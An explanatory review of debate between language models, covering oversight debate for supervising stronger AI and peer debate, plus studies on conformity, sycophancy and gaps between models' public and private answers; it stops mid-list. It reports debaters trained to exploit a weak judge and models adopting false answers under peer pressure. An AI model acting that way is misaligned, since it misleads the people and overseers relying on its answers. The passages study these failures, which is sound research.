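# Whether language models can reassess and revise their positions in adversarial debate

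## Two kinds of debate between language models

In debate between language models, two or more AI systems, often copies of one model, argue in text over the answer to a question. Researchers use the term for two different methods. In oversight debate, two models argue before a weaker judge, human or model, to help the judge assess an answer it could not check alone. In peer debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again, with the aim of producing a more accurate joint answer. Oversight debate came first, in a 2018 proposal for keeping AI systems honest once they know more than the people supervising them. Peer debate followed in 2023. The literature mostly calls peer debate "multi-agent debate", though *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) also mentions "multi-agent deliberation", which is arguably a better name.

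In both kinds of debate, the models that argue are called debaters. A debater's position is the answer it currently gives to the question, and its assigned side is the answer it was told to defend. These can differ, since a model told to defend a wrong answer may well give the right one when asked directly.

### Oversight debate

Companies train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or compare outputs and training pushes the model towards outputs that score well. If the raters cannot tell a true answer from a plausible one, the training rewards plausibility.

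*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a debate between two equally strong AI systems. Both agents see the question, and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning one agent's gain is the other's loss, so neither benefits from covering for the other.

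The argument that debate favours the truth rests on one claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A debater defending a false answer must rely on a false step somewhere in its argument, and its opponent wins by finding one and showing it to the judge. If the claim holds, lying loses against a competent opponent, so a debater whose only goal is to win does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues hope that both agents will behave this way at equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. They say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

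Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the judge switches to Alaska. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge may change their mind at every step, but Alice may not change her answer. If she responds to Bali by proposing Hawaii, she has conceded that Alaska was not the best answer, and Bob should win. Irving and colleagues grant that this is unnatural in human discussion, where both sides learn as they go, but they are interested in debate after training, when each agent already opens with its best case.

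The restriction also keeps debates short. All the considerations for and against Bali form an enormous tree, and a debate follows a single path down it, towards the point the two sides most dispute. Complexity theory gives an idealised version of this argument. Suppose a judge, H, can run only fast (polynomial-time) checks. Alone, H can answer the questions in the class P. If one agent supplies evidence x about a question q, H can answer the questions in NP, where the answer is yes if there is some x for which H(q, x) accepts. If an opponent may then reply with any y, the answer is yes only if there is an x that H accepts whatever the reply. With polynomially many turns and perfect play, H can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

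For example, suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below a million. The judge also asks her for the counts in the lower and upper halves of that range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half, Bob again identifies a wrong count, and after about twenty rounds they reach a single number, which the judge tests for primality. The judge only has to do some addition and that one test. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, and it assumes perfect play and claims that split cleanly into parts.

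Self-play is supposed to produce approximately perfect play. In self-play, a model trains by playing against copies of itself, as AlphaZero did at Go. As one copy improves, the other faces a harder opponent. After training, the system can give its opening answer without holding the debate.

The 2018 paper tested the idea only on images of handwritten digits. Two search algorithms, one honest and one lying, each named a digit and then took turns revealing pixels to a classifier that could not see the rest of the image. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six pixels and the liar had to name its false digit in advance. Accuracy was only 74.4% when the liar could change its answer during the game.

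The same paper lists many worries. Human judges may stick to what they already believed. Self-play may cycle, with both agents learning honesty and losing the ability to refute lies, after which one goes back to lying. The paper also concedes that training a superhuman system to be convincing sounds dangerous.

Later experiments needed a baseline to compare with debate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used "consultancy", in which a single expert argues to the judge for one answer, with no opponent, and the answer is wrong half the time. They meant it to represent a worst case of RLHF, a persuasive but unreliable adviser. Their debaters were people, many of them from New York University's debate team, arguing about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. Judges chose correctly 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies.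 When GPT-4 argued in place of people, the difference disappeared.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Pro argue before model judges, most of them weaker, on nine tasks. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but they note that this is a low bar because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped most judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Otherwise, it gave weaker judges little or no benefit. Neither experiment trained a debater to win, so both bear only indirectly on a proposal about training. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) surveys later work that did train debaters, including a case where debaters trained against a weaker model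 judge also learned to exploit it.

### Peer debate

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a method of debate that involves no supervisor. Several copies of one model answer a question independently. Each copy then receives the others' full solutions and a prompt to use them as additional information and give an updated answer. This step can repeat. Du and colleagues mostly ran three copies of GPT-3.5 for two rounds, and reported better arithmetic than from a single copy (82% against 67%), among other gains. The copies nearly always ended up agreeing. In later versions, a majority vote commonly settles any remaining disagreement.

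Prompts that made a copy more stubborn about its own solution led to longer debates and better final answers. Du and colleagues found their models rather "agreeable" by default and suspected that training on human feedback was the cause. They also saw groups agree on a wrong answer and confidently affirm it.

*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang et al., 2023) describes a debate between two models with a third as judge. The affirmative debater gives its answer, then the negative debater, instructed to disagree, gives its reasons and its own answer. After each round, the judge decides whether the correct solution has emerged. If none has by the last round, the judge extracts the best answer from the transcript. One test question asks how many times a small circle turns as it rolls once around a circle with three times its radius. The answer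 is four rather than the intuitive three, because the trip around the large circle adds a turn. The negative debater argued for four on these grounds, and the judge accepted that answer.

Like oversight debate, this kind of peer debate has opposing sides and a judge, but its purpose is different. In the main experiments the judge was the same model as the debaters, so there was no gap in ability for the debate to overcome. The judge's job was to get a good answer from the discussion, and the opposition was meant to make the model reconsider its first answer. Liang and colleagues found that moderate opposition worked best. Telling the debaters to disagree on every point gave worse translations than a milder instruction did.

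### One puzzle in both formats

Du and colleagues print a transcript about a treasure chest. It holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. How many gems are there? (There are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so 595.)

In the peer debate, the first copy subtracts the 35 in the wrong place, resorts to trial and error and answers 225. The second answers 595. After they read each other's work, the first copy accepts that there are 140 rubies but subtracts another 35 from the emeralds and arrives at 560, while the second keeps its answer. After one more exchange, the first copy also answers 595. Over the whole debate, this is a beneficial change, from a wrong answer to the correct one. If the second copy had switched from 595 to 225, that would have been a harmful change, from a correct answer to a wrong one. The step from 225 to 560 is neither because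 both answers are wrong, although the reasoning improved.

In an invented example of oversight debate, the judge can follow one line of arithmetic but cannot work out the whole sum. The experimenters assign two debaters different answers to a puzzle about gems, 595 to the first and 560 to the second. The second debater argues that the number of emeralds is twice the number of rubies, minus 35. The first replies that the puzzle subtracts 35 only from the number of diamonds, to get the number of rubies. The judge rereads that clause of the puzzle and sees that the first debater is right. The second debater may see this too, but the rules do not let it concede and switch, so it has to find another argument for 560.

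| | Peer debate | Oversight debate, sides assigned |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | One debater answers 225, the other 595 | One debater defends 560, the other 595; the judge is undecided |
| After the first exchange | 560 and 595 | The same two answers; the judge starts to lean |
| At the end | Both answer 595 | The same two answers; the judge picks 595 |
| Who may change position | The debaters | The judge |

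Debate experiments conventionally assign each model a side, but in the 2018 game the agents choose what to argue for, and both could have opened with 595. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), each debater argues for its assigned answer in every round. Kenton and colleagues adapted those prompts and tell the debater that "you have confirmed" which answer it will defend.

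These experiments measure whether the judge changes its mind, rather than the debaters. Carro and colleagues asked judges for their answer before and after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. The effect on model judges was less consistent. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

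A few recent formats fall between the two kinds. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a critic chooses whether to agree with a proposed answer and must then stick to its choice. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further with an oversight method in which debaters are meant to revise their positions, working together until they agree or have isolated the exact point on which they differ. Non-expert models then judged correctly 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after standard debate.

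### Why the difference matters

Most of the evidence about revision comes from peer debate, because experimenters can compare the answers given before and after the exchange and count the changes in each direction. In an oversight experiment with assigned sides, a model that defends 560 for three rounds may have found its opponent entirely convincing, but readers can't tell from the transcript. Carro and colleagues required each debater to argue consistently from a general stance, because models tuned to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a shared view and differ only in wording.

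The safety argument for debate is that a debater will expose its opponent's falsehoods because it gains by doing so. This applies to oversight debate but not to peer debate, where copies that all share a mistake have no particular reason to point it out.

Evidence from peer debate probably carries over quite well to model judges. A judge reads arguments and updates, roughly as a peer debater does in its second round. A model that gives way to a confident but mistaken peer will presumably do the same for a confident but mistaken debater, though a judge also hears from an opponent. The evidence is a weaker guide to how debaters will behave. The peer debaters of 2023 were chatbots following a prompt, with no reward for winning. Self-play training would directly affect how readily a model concedes, so one that concedes readily before training might never concede afterwards, whether or not it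 still recognises a good argument.

Even in the 2018 game, however, a debater has to assess its own case. In the holiday example, the exchange ends when one agent resigns because it no longer believes it can change the judge's mind. That belief is about the judge rather than the truth, so an agent may see that its answer is false and still expect to win.

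## When a changed answer counts as a revision

Suppose a debater has answered 560 to the gem puzzle. A peer argues that the answer is 595 because, like 175 and 35, it is a multiple of 35. This gives no reason to prefer 595, since 560 is also a multiple of 35. The debater switches anyway to 595, which happens to be the correct answer.

Comparing the debater's answers before and after the debate would show a beneficial change, but not why the debater switched. It might have switched anyway if someone had just asked it again, or it might have copied the peer's number and ignored the argument. It may have found the argument convincing, or seeing a different number may have led it to redo its own sum and notice the extra 35 it had subtracted.

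A change of position is a revision if a reason or an argument caused it, meaning that the debater would otherwise have kept its answer. If the debater would have switched anyway, the change is reconsideration instability. If it only copied the peer's number, the change is conformity. If it was persuaded by the flawed point about multiples of 35, it revised its position for a bad reason. If it found its own mistake, it revised for a good reason, but that reason did not come from the peer's argument.

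### Good reasons and right answers

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge a change by the support available to the model at the time, because the model has no access to the answer key. Whether a change is warranted is therefore separate from whether the new answer is right, since credible evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and a baseless claim can be true. By this standard, a debater that accepts the argument about multiples of 35 makes an unwarranted change, even though its new answer happens to be correct. A debater that accepts such arguments would also switch from 595 back to 560 if the next peer used the same argument in reverse.

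Under Bayes's rule, the odds of 595 against 560 after hearing an argument should equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times likelier one is to hear that argument if 595 is correct than if 560 is. A peer can make the point about multiples of 35 equally well for either answer, so the multiplier is 1 and the odds should not change. *BASIL* (2025) uses such a Bayesian benchmark to separate rational updating from sycophancy, a model's tendency to defer to its user without good reason. The method does not require knowing which answer is correct.

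SycEval, a test in which a challenger rebuts a model's answer, counts any change in correctness as sycophancy. *FIGS* (2026) points out that this gives the same label to yielding to pressure and to correcting a mistake after a valid objection. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) does better by defining two kinds of change. In "unsupported yielding", a model abandons a correct answer after pushback that contains no new information. In "rational updating", it corrects a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. Neither definition covers a switch from 560 to 595 in response to a worthless argument.

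A peer's answer of 595 is some evidence even without an argument, because a competent peer is more likely to say 595 if it is correct. Social psychologists call it informational conformity when people treat others' answers as evidence, and normative conformity when they go along to fit in. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) reports both kinds in most of the six models it tested. Shapira and colleagues found signs of the informational kind in GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models, which adopted a false claim more often the more accurate its source was said to be. Telling the models that only a private grader would see their answer, and not the user who had made the claim, made little difference.

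Going along with the majority can therefore be sensible, although copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among four of them is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent sources. But if debaters consider only how many others hold each answer, a majority vote would provide much the same benefit without the debate.

### Changes of role

A debater in an oversight experiment may also switch from arguing for 560 to arguing for 595 between runs because the experimenters swapped its assigned side, so the switch is not evidence of its own position.

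Agents can also leave their assigned roles without being told to. In *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) had copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo discuss international politics, each playing a person of a particular nationality. In collaborative discussions, about 0.5% of messages came from an agent speaking as the wrong nationality. The rate fell to 0.018% when the researchers told agents to debate and stay in character.

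Baltaji and colleagues also asked each agent for its opinion in private before and after the discussion, which helps to separate a lasting change from one that an agent expresses only in front of the others. They use "conformity" only for the temporary kind, where an agent sides with its teammates during the discussion but expresses a different view in private both before and after. The word usually also covers a lasting switch to the majority's answer. A private answer is still only something the model wrote, and *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) cautions against inferring an underlying belief from any one measure.

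### The no-peer control

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared each debater with itself to find out how many of the changed answers in a peer debate are caused by the peers. Five copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering subjects from law to physics. The copies disagreed on 1,048 of them. Eight of these lacked second-round data, which left 1,040 questions, or 5,200 debater-question pairs.

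Each debater then answered these questions again under three conditions, in separate calls that all started from the same first answer. In the self-reflection condition, the prompt contained only the question and the debater's own first answer. The stance-only condition added the four peers' answers, and the full-reasoning condition added both their answers and their reasoning. Every prompt ended by asking the debater to reconsider.

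Hao and colleagues assign each change to a source by a fixed rule. If a debater changed its answer under self-reflection, they call the change reconsideration instability, whatever happened in the other conditions. If it kept its answer under self-reflection but switched to a peer's answer in the stance-only condition, they call the change strict conformity. If it kept its answer in both conditions and switched to a peer's answer only when shown the peer's full reasoning, they call the change reasoning-only peer adoption.

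| Category | Pairs | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration instability | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Strict conformity | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Reasoning-only peer adoption | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Other patterns | 143 | – | – | – |
| No change in any condition | 1,687 | – | – | – |

In 37% of the pairs, the debater changed its answer with no peer involved. In 960 (29.3%) of the other 3,277 pairs, the debater adopted a peer's answer in the stance-only condition, where it saw only the peers' answers. Across all pairs in that condition, debaters switched to a peer's answer in 2,141, but in more than half of these the debater had also changed its answer when asked alone, so the peers' influence would have looked much larger without the control.

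The debater that went from 560 to 595 could belong in any of the first three rows, depending on what it would have done in the other conditions. The third row most closely matches revision through argument, but it contains only 9% of the pairs, and its changes introduced 166 errors while correcting 146. The changes that debaters made alone had the best record, partly because of how the pairs were sorted. A debater that easily notices its mistake will correct it alone and never reach the later rows.

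### Did the peers help?

The raw counts of corrections and errors are hard to compare because debaters had unequal opportunities to make each. A debater can copy a correct answer only if a peer has given one. Of the 1,811 debaters that were wrong and kept their answer under self-reflection, 891 had no correct peer. In the stance-only condition, 349 of the remaining 920 (38%) switched to the correct answer, while 295 of the 1,466 debaters that were initially right (20%) switched to a wrong one.

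This comparison still makes the peers' influence look better than it was, because debaters with correct answers usually had more peers who agreed with them, and debaters with such support rarely switch. Hao and colleagues therefore calculated switching rates for right and wrong debaters according to how many peers shared their first answer, then averaged these rates using the same weights for both groups. After this adjustment, 33.1% of the wrong debaters adopted the correct answer and 24.4% of the right ones adopted an error, which halved the gap to 8.75 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.27 to 13.44). With full reasoning, the rates rose to 40.4% and 32.1%, but the gap stayed about the same. GPT-4o was thus somewhat more likely to correct an error than to adopt one, but the reasoning did not make it more selective.

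Debaters can switch to the right answer because their peers gave it, without reading any argument for it. In a further experiment, Hao and colleagues took 250 debaters with wrong answers, controlled what the four peers answered and left out their reasoning. Accuracy was 5.6% when no peer was correct, 14.0% with one correct peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

Seeing other debaters' stances or full reasoning did not improve the group's decision beyond what reconsidering alone achieved. Across all 4,900 questions, a majority vote on the first answers was right 76.22% of the time. This rose to 77.35% after self-reflection, 77.18% after stance-only exposure and 77.35% after full reasoning, which used 57% more tokens (the chunks of text that models process) than self-reflection. Compared with self-reflection, full reasoning corrected 107 majority answers and made 107 others wrong. Individual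 debaters' accuracy rose from 42.17% to 45.87% on the questions they had disagreed about, but a debater that joins an already correct majority raises its own score without changing the vote's outcome. The result comes from a single round among copies of one model, so it is weak evidence about mixed groups or longer debates.

### How far to trust the control

Reconsideration instability depends on the wording of the prompt. Hao and colleagues tried two wordings on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. All three conditions in the main experiment used "reconsider", so the comparison between them is fair. But if the prompts had used the milder "answer again", more debaters would probably have kept their answers when asked alone, and more of the changes in the other conditions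 would have counted as conformity.

What the debater can see of its earlier answers also matters. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B about the latitudes of cities and then let it answer again, sometimes with advice from a fictitious second model. It changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the prompt hid its first answer and 13.1% when the prompt showed it. It never changed its answer when it could see the first one and received no advice. The debaters in Hao and colleagues' experiment could see their previous answer but not the reasoning behind it.

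A single call is also an unreliable test of what a debater would have answered alone. When Hao and colleagues asked GPT-4o each GPQA question three times in identical calls, 22.4% of the pairs of answers disagreed. Some of the 960 cases of strict conformity presumably involve debaters that might well have changed their answers on a second attempt alone, and happened to match a peer's.

The rule can also miss peer influence. Suppose our debater moves from 560 to 630 when asked alone, but to 595 after seeing its peers' answers. The rule classifies the change as reconsideration instability, even though the peers' answers determined its final answer. Of the 2,436 changes in the stance-only condition, 1,342 came from debaters that had also changed their answer when asked alone, and the two new answers were not always the same.

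Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, found something similar with seven models from different companies that judged whether pieces of code were correct. Before any second look, they agreed unanimously on 43.2% of the items. A second look with no peer information raised this to 83.6%, which is 79.6% of the rise that a full round of debate produced. Showing the judges their peers' verdicts without reasoning took the figure to 91.5% of that rise, and full debate added another 4.3 percentage points of unanimity. Yet the judges changed about the same share of verdicts in every condition, between 10.4% and 11.8%. When Shu replaced the peers' verdicts with random ones, 89.5% of the changes went towards whichever verdict the fake majority favoured. Peers seem to have had more effect on which verdicts changed than on how many did. (Shu had to drop items where a judge's reply was unreadable,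 and these were disproportionately the contested ones.)

"Instability" may also be an unfair name for some of what debaters do alone. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Limited to 96 tokens, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers. With 1,024 tokens it corrected 43.2%, while the share of right answers it abandoned rose only from 8.4% to 13.6%. The challenge did hint that the answer was wrong, but it was the same hint both times, so the extra corrections must have come from the model's own working. By the definition above these are revisions, for reasons that the model found itself. Hao and colleagues' prompt also asked for reasoning before the answer, so the 727 solitary corrections in their table probably include many real revisions. The control shows only that the debaters did not need peers to make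 them. (Why unaided review sometimes works and often fails is a separate question.)

Models also differ widely in how often they change their answers under self-reflection. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.91% and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.07%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.83% when it could see its peers' answers, so seeing them may have made its answers more stable. A control that removes the answers each model changed under self-reflection leaves very different sets, so the models' rates of strict conformity are hard to compare.

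### Needing an argument and needing a good one

Suppose the debater with 560 keeps its answer when asked alone and when it sees that a peer answered 595, and switches only after reading the peer's text about multiples of 35. Under Hao and colleagues' rule, this counts as reasoning-only peer adoption, from wrong to right, and it would count as the same if the peer had explained the subtraction properly. The category shows that the peer's text made a difference, but not whether the debater followed the logic.

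Another of their experiments suggests that a peer can often change a model's answer without a logical argument. They selected 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead and had one peer propose a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted it 64.4% of the time when the peer only stated it, and 64.8% when the peer also asserted that it was correct. The rate rose to 78.2% when the peer added two paragraphs of filler saying that the option suited the overall direction of the question, and to 87.0% when the peer gave a plausible but false argument about the question itself.

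DeepSeek-V4-Flash was less swayed by filler, which lowered its adoption rate to 11.8%, from 23.8% with a bare assertion. The false argument raised the rate to 37.2%, and Qwen3-Plus was also most susceptible to the false argument. These comparisons are rough because the persuasive versions were longer. In the prompt, each model was also told that its previous answer had been the correct one, but GPT-4o had actually given a wrong answer in 247 of the 500 cases. In 193 of those, the peer's wrong answer was the same one GPT-4o had first given, so adopting that answer was arguably a return to its own view.

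Hao and colleagues told debaters to switch only if they could identify a concrete reason why their first answer was wrong. Among the fifth of debaters that a statistical model rated most likely to adopt a peer's answer, the instruction reduced harmful adoption by an estimated 1.4 percentage points and beneficial adoption by 2.1, with no detectable effect on accuracy. It apparently made debaters more reluctant to switch but no better at judging when they should.

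Shapira and colleagues found the same trade-off in newer models. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also accepted suggestions from apparently reliable sources less often (27% compared with 98%). Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 sometimes failed to update when it should have.

A better test of revision is whether changes of position correlate with the validity of arguments rather than with confidence or the number of peers who agree. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) proposes this as a criterion for effective debate. In the gem puzzle, one could give the debater the same argument for 630, which is also a multiple of 35. If it adopts 630 as readily as 595, the bad argument is causing the change. If it adopts only 595, it has probably checked the sum. One could then replace the bad argument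 for 595 with a sound one of the same length and see whether the debater switches more often. Hao and colleagues' constructed arguments all favour wrong answers, so they measure how easily a model accepts a bad argument but not how much more readily it accepts a good one.

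## What a model says and what it still represents

Suppose a debater has answered 595 to the gem puzzle and three peers all answer 560. It might reply that its peers make a good point about the emeralds and still give 595 as its answer. Or it might switch to 560 while its internal computation still arrives at 280 emeralds, the number that leads to 595. Describing such cases takes four separate measurements:

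- Expressed agreement is what the debater writes about a peer's argument.
- The stated answer is what it gives as its answer to the question itself.
- The probability of that answer is how likely the model was to produce it. A debater that had a 60% chance of answering 595 and one that had a 99% chance can produce identical transcripts.
- Internal activations are the numbers a model computes on the way to its output. They can encode facts that never appear in its text.

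The no-peer control that Hao and colleagues used compares only stated answers.

### Agreement without a change of answer

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Chen Qian measured agreement, answers and probabilities in the same debates. Groups of two or three models discussed 50 opinion questions from international surveys. Some groups contained only copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some contained different GPT-5.6 models, and some mixed Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, which come from other companies. The questions have no correct answers, so the experiment measures whether debaters change position, not whether their answers improve.

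Each debater first chose an option alone and wrote a paragraph defending it. At each later turn, it replied to a peer's argument, rated how much it agreed, and gave its current option and position. The peer saw only the reply. Qian also varied the tone. Friendly instructions told the debater to look for common ground and concede readily, while hostile ones told it to stress-test every position and agree only if genuinely convinced. Neutral turns had no instruction about tone.

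| Layer | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | How often the debater reports strong agreement with its peer | 70.7–96.3% of replies under friendly instructions, 9.5–19.3% under hostile ones |
| B | Whether an outside model reads the same level of agreement in the reply | Same rating for 81.8–92.2% of replies |
| C | How often the debater switches option between its turns | 4.1–5.2% of turns, in two-member debates |
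| D | How far the probability of its current option moves after a peer disagrees | Up 3.0 percentage points for Qwen3.8-27B, down 1.3 for Inkling |
| E | How often its last option matches its first | 92.2–96.6% of comparisons |

Tone instructions strongly affected what the debaters wrote about each other, but final answers rarely differed from initial ones in any group. The tone of such a debate is therefore better evidence of the prompt than of the debaters' positions.

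The rating concerns the peer's argument, so some of this agreement came from debaters that had chosen the same option as their peer from the start. Terra and Inkling, for example, both completely disagreed that university matters more for boys than for girls. Under hostile instructions, Terra objected to two of Inkling's reasons, including its claim that university is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both corrections and rewrote its paragraph but kept its answer, so a count of changed answers would not include this revision.

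Debaters switched options much more often when they conceded to a peer than when they continued to disagree. When a peer had mostly disagreed with a debater and the debater then strongly agreed with the peer, the debater switched in all 16 turns among copies of Terra and all 19 among the different GPT-5.6 models, but in only 11 of 20 turns in the mixed groups. Debaters that continued to disagree switched at most 3.1% of the time. The prompt told debaters to keep their option consistent with their reply, which probably strengthened the link between conceding and switching.

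Qian also privately instructed one debater in each mixed pair to argue against its peer's conclusion. The peer then reported mild disagreement in 76.0% of its replies, up from 25.7% in the natural debates, but it changed its chosen option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in the natural debates. Qian suggests that models working from the same prompt and similar knowledge can give each other little new information. In one of the few real switches, Terra changed its answer about the morality of homosexuality from "not a moral issue" to "morally acceptable" after Inkling pointed out how people ordinarily understand the survey question. Resisting a forced argument isn't necessarily a fault, since a model should not become more sympathetic to the idea that boys deserve more education just because its opponent was told to defend it.

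### The probability behind an answer

Before writing each token, a language model computes a probability for every token it could write next. Qian could read these probabilities only for Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. In a separate request that was not added to the debate, Qian gave each model the discussion so far and required it to reply with the letter of one option, with its reasoning switched off.

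On average, Qwen gave 45.9% to the option it would choose when it saw only the question, and 93.0% once the discussion included its own first answer. For Inkling, the figure rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. After that, the probabilities hardly moved. Qian attributes the jump to the debater having stated an answer at all. If so, the 93.0% partly measures how strongly a model tends to repeat itself, and it would be a mistake to read it as 93% confidence that the answer is right. (What debaters report when asked for their confidence is another matter again.)

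A second probe revealed changes that did not show up in the option probabilities. Each model rated its own earlier paragraph from 1 to 7, after either the peer's real argument or filler of about the same length. When a peer had disagreed, Qwen's most likely rating fell from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 comparisons. When a peer had strongly agreed, this happened in 1 of 87. Qwen thus became less committed to its reasons but remained almost certain to repeat its conclusion. Inkling's rating rarely changed.

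### Compliance and acceptance

When someone gives in to a group, social psychologists call the outward change public compliance and the inward one private acceptance. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, actors unanimously gave a wrong answer, and participants who repeated it mostly kept their own view when asked in private.

Questioning models privately, as Baltaji and colleagues did, has revealed gaps in both directions between their public and private answers. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), groups of 20 agents had private views that conflicted with a group norm. Across eight models, 64–94% of these agents conformed in public. This resembles Asch's result, although here the experimenter had assigned the private views.

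*Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, and three of them kept repeating the same false answer. Across six models, the other agents gave that answer in private after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it in the chat in only 19.7%. One agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered in private that the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born in Orchies, which is false. In the chat, it only noted how many of its peers had said Amsterdam and asked about the discrepancy.

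The private question told agents to draw on the discussion, so they might have been summarising it. Huang and colleagues asked again for the agent's own view, and 86.4% of the false answers remained. Part of the gap between private answers and public statements presumably arises because agents in an open chat don't have to state an answer. Even so, agents that privately gave the true answer rejected the falsehood in 61.9% of their turns, while those that privately gave the false one endorsed it in only 34.3%. Three agents out of ten are also a minority, and Huang and colleagues note that minorities in human groups tend to change others' private judgement more than their public behaviour.

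*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses agents' private answers to distinguish two ways of joining a majority. An agent that had privately disagreed with the majority counts as withholding dissent if it then states the majority's answer. If its new private answer also matches the majority's, it has internalised that answer. Models that reason before answering withheld dissent less but internalised the majority's answer more, and switching off reasoning in the same model reduced internalisation. More reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee more independence, although these agents exchanged only recommendations and single clues, not extended arguments.

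A private answer is only an output, which is one reason not to call it the model's belief. Another is that a debater carries nothing from one call to the next except the text in its prompt, whereas Asch's participants kept their opinions after the experiment. Huang and colleagues therefore use "private belief" to mean the answer an agent gives from its current context. Mansuri and colleagues likewise don't claim that the private answer is what the model believes. We also expect a person's belief to show up in many situations, which a single question cannot establish.

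### Acting on a changed view

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model that changes its stated view also acts differently. It defines a stated belief as the model's response when asked what it believes, and measures behaviour separately. Pairs of models debated moral dilemmas and requests that one model would fulfil and the other refuse. In one dilemma, street artists want to perform without all the permits they need. Before and after the debate, each model chose between two statements about the case and, separately, described what it would do as the city official in charge. GPT-5-mini then judged which side that action favoured.

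Models changed their stated views and their behaviour at different rates. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5 changed its stated view in 54.7% of cases and its behaviour in 40.6%. The figures were 44.4% and 23.9% for DeepSeek V3.1, and 24.4% and 17.8% for GPT-OSS-120B. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its behaviour (40.0%) more often than its stated view (24.9%). When a model tried to persuade GPT-5 with facts and data, GPT-5's figures rose to 72.7% and 43.3%. In the persuasion tests on GPT-5 and Claude, stated views changed early, while behaviour kept shifting as the conversation grew longer.

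The gap might partly come from the measurements. When asked about the performance, one model proposed allowing it under many conditions, including a noise limit and a cut-off time, and the judge had to assign this compromise to one of two sides. The shifts also include any changes that would have occurred if the models had been asked twice without a debate. The shifts are much larger than those Qian found, where fewer than 8% of final options differed from the first. Geng and colleagues picked cases on which the models disagreed, so their debaters had more to argue about.

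### Reading a premise that nobody stated

All the measurements so far use a model's outputs. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, looked inside models that had just given in to a majority. They first tried to read the model's own multiple-choice answer from its activations, but the method failed a basic check. When a coordinator told a model which letter to report regardless of its own answer, the readout did not rank the model's own letter first in any of 1,000 cases.

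They then looked for a premise of the answer instead. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to get from the church to Spain and then from Spain to Madrid. Spain is the "bridge", and nobody in the experiment mentions it. The model first answers alone, then answers again after three scripted peers all say Rome. If its second answer is Rome, they check whether its activations still encode Spain.

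The readout works as follows:

1. A model processes text through a stack of layers, between 32 and 64 in the models tested. Each layer updates a long list of numbers for every token.
2. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for each token in its vocabulary. These scores determine what it writes next.
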